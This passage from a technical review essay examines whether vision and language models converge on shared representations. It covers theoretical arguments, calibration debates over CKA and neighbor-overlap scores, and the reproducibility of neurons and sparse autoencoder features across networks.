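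Huh and colleagues respond by citing earlier theory and experiments, which suggest that practical predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence. They also ran a test on colors. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and computed the PMI of their colors. For text, they put 20 color words into sentences such as "The color red" and took the vectors from two language models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in missing words. They then fitted a three-dimensional layout to each set of distances, rotating and scaling it to match a standard map of human color perception. The layouts looked roughly alike.

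This result is encouraging, particularly because the model that fills in words is not contrastive. But the image side was a table of counts, not a trained network, so the test is stronger evidence that pixels and words carry similar statistics about color than that networks learn those statistics. Color is also a favorable case because it has only three dimensions and its main regions have common names.

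### Why larger models should agree more

The third premise combines three pressures. The first is the number of tasks, because every task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations.

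Capacity alone could also make models diverge, because a larger network has more ways to compute the same outputs. Huh and colleagues therefore also rely on a bias toward simple solutions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. The bias can come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, or from training itself. This bias is probably the weakest part of the premise, since some networks give correct outputs but have fractured internal representations.

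As evidence for the effect of tasks, Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other classification tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as close together. However, the 78 included dozens of small networks trained on different realistic and synthetic image sets, so the weaker models may have differed partly because of their training data.

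In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) found a different cause of convergence by studying a case simple enough to solve exactly. They used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, and placed each network between fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. Each layer can undo an invertible linear map in the layer before it, so almost all of the lowest-error solutions have different geometries.

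Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the weights using small random batches of data. To a good approximation, this adds a penalty on the size of the updates. Ziyin and Chuang prove that among the lowest-error solutions, those that minimize the penalty all have the same geometry in every layer, up to scale. This holds even if two networks have different widths and depths, and if one network's inputs are the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix.

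*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) notes that all of these solutions compute the same function, so they have the same capacity and simplicity. Neither pressure can therefore explain why training picks the matching ones. Huh and colleagues list weight decay as a source of convergence, but in this model it works against the effect that aligns the networks. Their three pressures may still matter in real networks, which are not linear. But the proof shows that networks can converge for reasons unrelated to capability. Like the PMI derivation, it assumes that the inputs lose no information.

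### A theorem for separately trained models

Balestriero and LeCun prove convergence for a type of network that people actually train. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while an extra term in the objective stops it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem covers any number of JEPAs, each trained on a different kind of data and never exposed to the others'. They learn the same representation up to one rotation each, under these conditions:

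- The world has a finite number of states, and each kind of data renders every state as a different input.
- Positive pairs link the same world states, equally often, in every kind of data.
- The encoders share one training objective, and each reaches its true minimum on unlimited data.
- The minimum is unique except for rotation.

In the proof, each input stands for exactly one state, so an encoder is in effect a function from states to vectors. Written this way, the image encoder and the text encoder have the same objective and therefore the same minima, which differ from one another only by rotation.

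The argument depends mostly on the uniqueness condition. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for encoders that minimize the squared distance between paired vectors while keeping each of the k dimensions at mean 0 and variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others. The solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of a normalized table of pairs, excluding the constant one. It is unique if the k-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next.

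In the color example, the eigenvalues after the constant one are 5/8 and 1/8. An encoder with one dimension must put red and orange at 0.71 and blue at −1.41, or flip all the signs. But if every pair of different colors occurred together equally often, these two eigenvalues would be equal. One encoder could then single out blue while another singled out red, and no rotation would match them.

Another theorem covers pairs that don't quite match. It limits their disagreement to a multiple of the difference between the two tables, divided by the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. In 300 small random worlds, the disagreement never exceeded 18% of this limit. The same reasoning suggests that directions with large gaps around them should agree well, while those near the end of the list need not agree at all. This is a problem for interpretability work on rare features, which probably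 fall among the directions with weaker guarantees.

The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between good and bad views. A good pair consists of separate observations of one scene, such as two people's captions of the same photograph, while a bad pair consists of altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of the photograph. Crops share lighting and viewpoint, and parts of one caption share its wording. An encoder trained on bad pairs can use dimensions to encode these details, which have no counterpart in the other kind of data.

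Balestriero and LeCun used Flickr photographs with five captions each to measure how much of a text encoder's representation the scene accounted for. The share was 80% in an encoder trained on good pairs, 66% in one trained on bad pairs, and 61% in one trained to predict the next fragment of text. The encoder trained on good pairs also agreed best with vision models.

The theorem doesn't cover the models that first suggested the hypothesis. DINOv2 learns from crops of images, and a language model in effect pairs the start of a document with its continuation, so both use bad views by this definition. Creating good views also requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. In the largest experiments, an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so information from images entered the text data. The result is so far better evidence that networks can be made to converge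 than that they converge by default.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument three years before Huh and colleagues. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts from physics instead of training. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its rotation angle. Wentworth claims that similarly short summaries capture how most physical systems affect things far away, that human concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

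*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the claim about different minds. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, and once this variable is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen, exactly when either observation alone is enough to work out her variable. Temperature meets this condition because it can be worked out from either part of the gas.

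Bob's variable determines Alice's because hers consists of information that the two parts share, and all such information must pass through his. Bob could use the full state of one part as his variable, so his is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if she can recover hers from that part alone. A version of the theorem also holds when these conditions are only approximately true.

This is a different kind of agreement from the one in the Platonic hypothesis, where distances match if the PMI argument works. Here Bob's variable contains Alice's concept, but the function that extracts it could be arbitrarily complicated, so a linear probe might not find it. Suitable variables also don't always exist.

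A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. The commenter distinguished the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that they are unique. Replying to a different commenter, Wentworth granted that minds can differ in which abstractions they use, and that people who never encounter snow will probably never use the concept of snow. But he ruled out two concepts of snow that differ only slightly. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review that formalizes several of Wentworth's results, criticizes the research program's progress and its relevance to alignment.

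### Agreement without Plato

Networks might also agree because people made all of their data and designed all of their architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favor designs that run well on existing chips. But Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world." The group's main evidence against the idea that human choices explain the agreement is that networks also agree across different datasets and kinds of data. Two models that learn from the same photographs may share only the quirks of that collection, but quirks are less likely to explain agreement between photographs and text.

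Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept the agreement but reject this explanation. They separate five claims: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the first, the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, and argue against the last.

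Dragons are their simplest counterexample. "Dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, the Portuguese word has the corresponding neighbors, and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern, even though there are no dragons to observe. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how people experience the world more than the world itself. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled.

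Ramidi and Scharp argue that words and pixels occur together in certain patterns because things occur together in the experience of the people who write the texts and take the photographs. Ordinary photographs record only light that humans can see, mostly from eye level. They also warn that common training methods could impose a similar geometry on any data, and that some of the agreement might be an artifact of the scores.

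These objections count against the idea that networks discover fundamental reality, but the PMI derivation doesn't need that idea. Huh and colleagues write that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise suggests a modest reading, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. On that reading, both sides explain the agreement by co-occurrence and differ mainly over whether it reflects the world or human experience of it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

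Researchers could still test the difference with data less shaped by people, such as recordings of light or sound outside the human range. If the agreement comes from human experience, networks trained on such data should agree less with language models, even when both are highly capable. Interpretability findings would then transfer well among models of photographs and text but poorly to systems trained on other kinds of measurement.

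## How far language and vision models agree

In 2024, the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis was a comparison between models trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each captioned picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbors a vision model and a language model had in common. They repeated this for every combination of the two models' layers and kept the highest score.

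Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbors with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, had the highest agreement, but it fell after further training to classify photographs.

The score only reached 0.16, though. That is about sixteen times chance, but it means two models shared fewer than two neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or real disagreement. Several groups worked on this in 2026 and disagreed about whether the models share anything finer than broad categories and whether agreement still rises with ability.

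### Scores that grow with the network

Gröger and colleagues found two reasons larger models might score higher that have nothing to do with what they learn. First, greater width raises the chance level of CKA, and the widest language model in the test had eight times as many units per layer as there were captions. Second, deeper models provide more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. A 24-layer vision model forms 288 pairs with a 12-layer language model and 1,920 with an 80-layer one.

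To correct for both, they calibrate the scores by shuffling the captions. After each shuffle, they score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, exactly as in the real comparison. Repeating this many times shows how high the score gets by chance. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

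Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on the Procrustes distance. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap, because the chance level of overlap doesn't depend on width. A variant of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are.

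They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis implies it. Maria Brbić, who heads the lab, said in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the project began when they asked why two untrained, independent models should score above zero. She also described the response from the group behind the original hypothesis as very constructive.

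Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. CKA's chance level varies from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions carry much of a layer's variance. The layer with the highest chance score largely determines the threshold for the whole network, even if a different layer matches the vision model best. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the smaller model now scores higher.

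They measured the trend in four families of language models, as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families.

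This is a good reason not to treat the lost CKA trend as proof that global structure fails to converge, but it doesn't prove that the structure converges. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Some of the group's predictions also failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia, but it barely did. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed.

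The 2024 procedure cuts off extreme activations before comparing the models, and this seemingly minor choice had an even larger effect. With it, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. With plain rescaling instead, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in neighbor overlap, which calibration leaves intact, can depend on how researchers prepare the activations.

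### Is there shared structure beyond neighbors?

Two models' distances could differ in a fairly harmless way, with all pairs of inputs ranked in the same order but on differently curved scales. Neighbor overlap would then be perfect, but CKA would not. Shi and colleagues tested for this by fitting a curve that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight line did, so the vision and language models in these tests really do differ in which inputs are far apart.

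*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a different method, minimum spanning trees, to look for shared global structure. Such a tree connects all the inputs using the smallest possible total link length, so it includes links between distant groups as well as between close neighbors. The study measures how much the links in two models' trees overlap. This overlap remained after calibration and generally rose with model capacity. When shared links also had to have similar lengths, the convergence was much weaker.

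The study concludes that models converge on global relations between inputs, but less on distances. However, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, close to their 84 to 85% share of each tree. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbor overlap at k = 1. The models did share more of the remaining links than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, so they have some structure in common beyond close neighbors, but there was no clear evidence that this part grows with model size.

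### Neighbors in a larger collection

The "close neighbors" in the 2024 test weren't necessarily very close, because the test used only 1,024 assorted pictures. The ten nearest to a given car might include a truck, a tractor and a parking garage. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and two colleagues kept the same 1,024 pairs but searched for their neighbors in much larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web. In a collection that large, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model might find a caption that mentions the same model of car, so the two can disagree even when both choices are reasonable.

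The overlap between DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in the largest at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the group's filter had missed, such as the same image shifted by a few pixels. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models or two image encoders, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding data does not automatically cause such a fall.

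The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbors, k, was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study is really agreement on broad categories. They found the same pattern for text and video and for text and audio, though only with collections of up to 100,000 items.

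Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from this finer scale. They measured overlap on photographs from COCO, a standard captioned collection, using sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the sets grew, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling. It fell by about 14% per doubling between two vision models, and by less than 1% between Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap expected by chance halves with each doubling.

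I think these results largely settle the dispute over neighbors. Both groups accept that a larger collection makes the test finer, and both find that as the collection grows, agreement falls much faster between vision and language models than between models of the same kind. The 2024 result is real, but it concerns groups of roughly the nearest 1% and provides little evidence about finer distinctions. An interpretability researcher could reasonably expect "vehicle" to have a counterpart in both kinds of model, but shouldn't assume the same for the difference between two similar cars.

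### How much of the gap comes from captions

Captions leave out details, and their wording also affects a language model's representation. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Fatih Kutlu treats the representation of a caption as the sum of two parts. One is the average over all captions that people might write for the scene, and the other is the deviation due to this particular caption. If the deviations are unrelated across captions and between text and images, then

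observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

The corrected CKA compares the averages. Text reliability is 1 if a model represents every caption of a scene identically, and falls as the choice of caption affects the representation more. Researchers can estimate it if each picture has at least two captions. Kutlu compared 16 language models with a large version of DINOv2, using 3,200 COCO photographs with five captions each. Every vision model saw the same single photograph of each scene, so image reliability was 1. The results for four of the language models were as follows.

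| Language model | Parameters | Observed CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 |

MiniLM is a small model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Its observed CKA with DINOv2 is far higher than that of models 300 times its size. But most of its lead comes from being less sensitive to wording, and after correction for this it falls slightly behind Pythia. On 5,000 video clips, it also led before correction but fell behind both Pythia and Qwen2.5 afterward. Ranking language models by their observed CKA with vision models therefore partly measures how insensitive they are to wording.

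The corrected figure is an estimate because it describes an average of infinitely many captions, which can't be measured directly. Kutlu tested the method on the video clips, which had 20 captions each, by using two captions to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 others. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on the photographs missed the precision target set in advance, so the COCO figures are somewhat less certain. Averaging captions also increased neighbor overlap, which rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five for the largest Pythia model.

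Koepke and colleagues found that overlap fell when they added several generated captions per picture as separate items, even though they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. In that setup, captions of the same picture compete for places among the neighbors. Averaging each picture's captions first removes this competition and some of the noise.

Some pictures also produce more agreement than others. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated four vision models' representations of the original 1,024 pictures into one shared space and measured how far apart the models placed each picture. Agreement with language models was up to twice as high on pictures that the vision models placed in similar positions as on other pictures. Leaving out the quarter of pictures on which the vision models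 disagreed most raised the score for every pair of models. The researchers used a neighbor-based variant of CKA, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the overlaps above.

### Would better descriptions close the gap?

Koepke and colleagues compared 12 language models with the vision model DINOv2, using ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words that Google's Gemini wrote for each image. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement was only 83 to 92% as high as between two vision models when measured by CKA, and 51 to 58% as high when measured by RSA.

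The two percentages differ because the largest directions of variation affect CKA more than RSA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions in each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Adding the smaller directions also made each model's distances steadily more like those of its own full representation, so these directions weren't just noise. Each model has a consistent finer organization that the other kind of model doesn't share.

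They summarize the models as agreeing on coarse structure and differing on fine structure, but one of their results complicates this. When they computed RSA separately within each ImageNet class, for example only among photographs of one dog breed, RSA between language and vision models was 77 to 85% of RSA between vision models, a smaller relative gap than for the whole set. With a thousand classes, almost all pairs in the whole set come from different classes, so the larger gap mostly concerns how individual photographs relate across classes. When they averaged each class into a single point, RSA between language and vision models rose to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

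These percentages also depend on which vision models are used as the reference. RSA was about 0.95 between versions of DINOv2 and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. A score of 0.55 is 58% of the first figure and 67% of the second. Other vision models agree far less with DINOv2. Kutlu found a CKA of about 0.12 between DINOv2 and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The model from a different family that best matched DINOv2 had a CKA of 0.679 with it on the COCO photographs, barely above the corrected 0.672 for the largest Pythia model.

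By that comparison, the gap between vision and language almost disappears, but it uses CKA, the score least sensitive to finer differences. The gap was also much larger on the video clips, at 0.139 for the same Pythia model. I think the video result is the fairer test because the two vision models were given different frames of each clip. Giving two models exactly the same input inflates their agreement, because both also respond to its accidental details. For pairs of language models given COCO captions, the median uncorrected CKA was 0.574 when both were given the same caption and 0.193 when they were given different captions of the same picture.

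Better captions therefore close part of the gap, and single-caption scores such as 0.16 understate what the models share. But richer captions stop helping while a clear gap remains, so missing detail doesn't explain all of it.

### Where the agreement lies

Most of these studies report only the best pair of layers. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, mapped the agreement across all layers. On the Wikipedia pictures, the overlap was highest, at 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Agreement appeared mainly in later layers, but the final layers never gave the highest score. Comparing only the final layers could therefore miss much of what two models share.

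Herbst and colleagues also compressed each representation to its largest directions of variation. About 100 dimensions, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120, were enough to preserve most of the overlap, but very strong compression destroyed the overlap. This fits reasonably well with the finding that three directions gave the highest RSA, since a few directions can separate broad categories, while choosing ten neighbors out of a thousand takes more detail. The language models' many other dimensions could hold features that play no part in their agreement with vision models.

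To make the scores easier to interpret, the researchers compared several kinds of model pair on COCO and on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people. Vision models paired with separately trained language models built for comparing texts reached an overlap above 0.3. They scored higher on both datasets than CLIP, which was trained jointly on images and text and scored 0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer jointly trained model, scored higher than either, at 0.407 and 0.445. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5.

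Models with no joint training can score higher than CLIP on neighborhood agreement. CLIP's training rewards it for matching each image with its own caption, which doesn't require the rest of the neighborhood to agree. Its text encoder also accepts only 77 word fragments at a time, so Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions and average the parts. That limit probably doesn't fully explain CLIP's lower score, because shortening the captions hardly changed the models' ranking. The result shows that separately trained models can agree substantially, but not that they match pictures with text better than CLIP does.

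### Does agreement still rise with ability?

If capable models converge, newer language models should agree with vision models more than older ones do. Koepke and colleagues extended the 2024 study's test to 55 language models and looked at those that beat its strongest model, Llama-3-70B, on at least one benchmark. They fitted a trend line to the older models' results and checked whether the newer models followed it.

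On four tests of knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement worse than guessing their average would have. This held for models with and without further training to follow instructions, and for all four sizes of DINOv2. The trend partly continued for predicting Wikipedia text and for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where the line explained 49% and 30% of the variation. But many recent models score close to the maximum on such tests, so the tests are a poor measure of further progress.

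Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were the cause, since those in the Wikipedia set are short and often barely describe the picture. For 21 language models, they compared each model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with its agreement with DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia set and 0.66 on DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, so clean, relevant captions seem to matter more than long ones. On a third set, with short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26 and not statistically significant.

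The correlation also depends on the ability being tested. On DOCCI, it was 0.73 for ARC, a set of school science questions, but not significant for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC draws on factual knowledge about the world, some of which vision models also represent, while arithmetic depends less on it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation across 21 models that include weak older ones can be strong even if agreement has stopped rising among the best. Koepke and colleagues tested the newer models specifically, but with poor captions. The DOCCI result shows that those captions hid part of the relationship, but it doesn't show that the strongest models are still converging. Repeating their test with DOCCI captions would test that directly.

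Sensitivity to wording can also create or hide a trend. In the Pythia family, observed CKA on COCO fell from 0.438 in the smallest model to 0.407 in the largest. Kutlu found that text reliability also fell, and that CKA corrected for reliability rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672. On the video clips, corrected CKA stayed almost flat. In the BLOOM family, observed CKA rose with size, but about two thirds of the increase came from better reliability. A change in observed CKA is therefore weak evidence about convergence unless researchers also measure reliability.

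Increasing model size is also not a particularly efficient way to produce agreement. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the kind of paired observations they recommend based on their theorem. It agreed with vision models more closely than did language models 660 times larger. This is hard to explain if general ability is the main cause of convergence, and it suggests that the training objective matters a great deal.

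### Agreement in what the models do

All of these scores compare where models place their inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) instead compares directions that affect what models produce. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, it computes the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, when added to the activations at a chosen layer. For an image classifier, it does the same with each category.

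A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligned the two sets of vectors. This is a stricter form of agreement than having the same neighbors. The study also took a word's vector from a text-only language model, rotated it into the space of a model that accepts both images and text, and added it to one region of an image. The second model then named a different object in that region, but not elsewhere in the image.

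This is consistent with the evidence that vision and language models differ in their finer organization. A vector for "dog" stands for a whole category, much like the class averages for which Koepke and colleagues found the strongest agreement in RSA. Two models could have closely matching directions for "dog" and "clock" and still differ in which of two dogs they represent as more similar to a third.

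## Features that recur across networks

Two networks can place inputs at similar distances from one another without having the same features. Two features strictly match if they respond to the same inputs, respond with the same relative strength, and have the same effect on the output when someone increases or decreases them. A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose two models read the same thousand words, and a feature in each model fires on the same four words. The activations on these words are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the other. Although the order is reversed, the correlation over the whole text is still 0.67, because both features are zero on the other 996 words. A high correlation between rare features therefore mostly shows that they fire on the same words. Two features could also match in inputs and strength but differ in effect. For example,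 one model might use its month detector to predict that a year comes next, while the other barely uses its own.

### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching units in five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The versions had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For every neuron in one version, the researchers found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million word fragments. They then subtracted a baseline:

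excess correlation = average over the other versions of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

Each mixture combines the neurons of one layer. If individual neurons had no special role, the mixtures would match about as well as the neurons do, so the excess would be near zero.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (just over 1%) had an excess above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, but the neurons above 0.5 usually had clear interpretations. Some fire on a particular letter, one right after a comma, and one in medical text. A neuron that recurred in one version usually recurred in all of them.

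*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at the next checkpoint. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

Models that differ only in their starting weights share just 1 to 4% of their neurons, which is very low for such similar models. But they could share far more features than neurons, because superposition spreads many features over several neurons. Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for shared features.

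### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took existing SAEs for pairs of related language models, such as the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. This method requires both models to split text into the same fragments. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose five most activating fragments had no word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

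For these pairs, the researchers compared how the features' directions were arranged in each model. Between the middle layers of the two Gemma models, a version of CCA that first discards small directions of variation gave a score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, against nearly zero. Invertible linear maps don't change CCA scores, so the two results suggest that the directions correspond but the distances between them differ considerably. The scores cover a selected fifth of the features. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but a CCA score of only about 0.03, so correlated activations did not guarantee a similar arrangement.

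The unmatched features could be real differences between the models or could come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, separated these two explanations by training pairs of SAEs on one model. Both SAEs in a pair received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

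By this definition, two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE fired on short strings inside longer words.

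This undermines any simple count of shared features. If a researcher trained one such SAE on each of two identical copies of Llama 3 8B, the count would put 70% of the features in only one copy. A count across different models therefore needs a ceiling, as comparisons with noisy brain recordings do. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured one by matching features between two SAEs on the same model, which gave a median correlation of 0.77. Between separate SAEs on different language models, the median was 0.45. Much of the apparent difference between models thus comes from the SAEs, although the ceiling was measured on only one pair of SAEs.

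### Why SAEs disagree

A larger sample of SAEs makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They compared only the decoder vectors, so their test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

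The unstable features contributed much less than the stable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and the effect was still smaller. Automatically written descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. The small effect of removing unstable features is reassuring for general use, but an average over many features can hide a few that matter a lot in rare situations.

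The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every SAE, though their individual directions differed. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but each feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. There are many ways to describe a plane with a limited set of directions, and the starting weights determine which one an SAE finds. Li and colleagues suspected much the same of the units in their image classifiers. The artificial data don't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

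The design of the SAE matters too. The following results are for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionaries of 16,384 features.

| SAE type | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
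| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable types of SAE explain less of the variance. More training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after training on ten billion activations.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations of Gemma 2. Training on 5 million activations gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the resulting features met the 0.7 standard. With 50 million, 29% did.

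At five million, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of the features. This agreement is weak evidence that the features match if even the closest partner is dissimilar, and partners can have quite different meanings. In a different type of SAE, one feature for words about cancer and other diseases had a partner that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

### Training one dictionary on several models

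Researchers can avoid having to match features between models by training one dictionary on several models at once. Feature 500, for example, is then the same entry for every model, although each model has its own direction for it. Rosetta Neurons instead matches units across separately trained vision models. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) translates whole activations between models so that an existing SAE can work on a second model.

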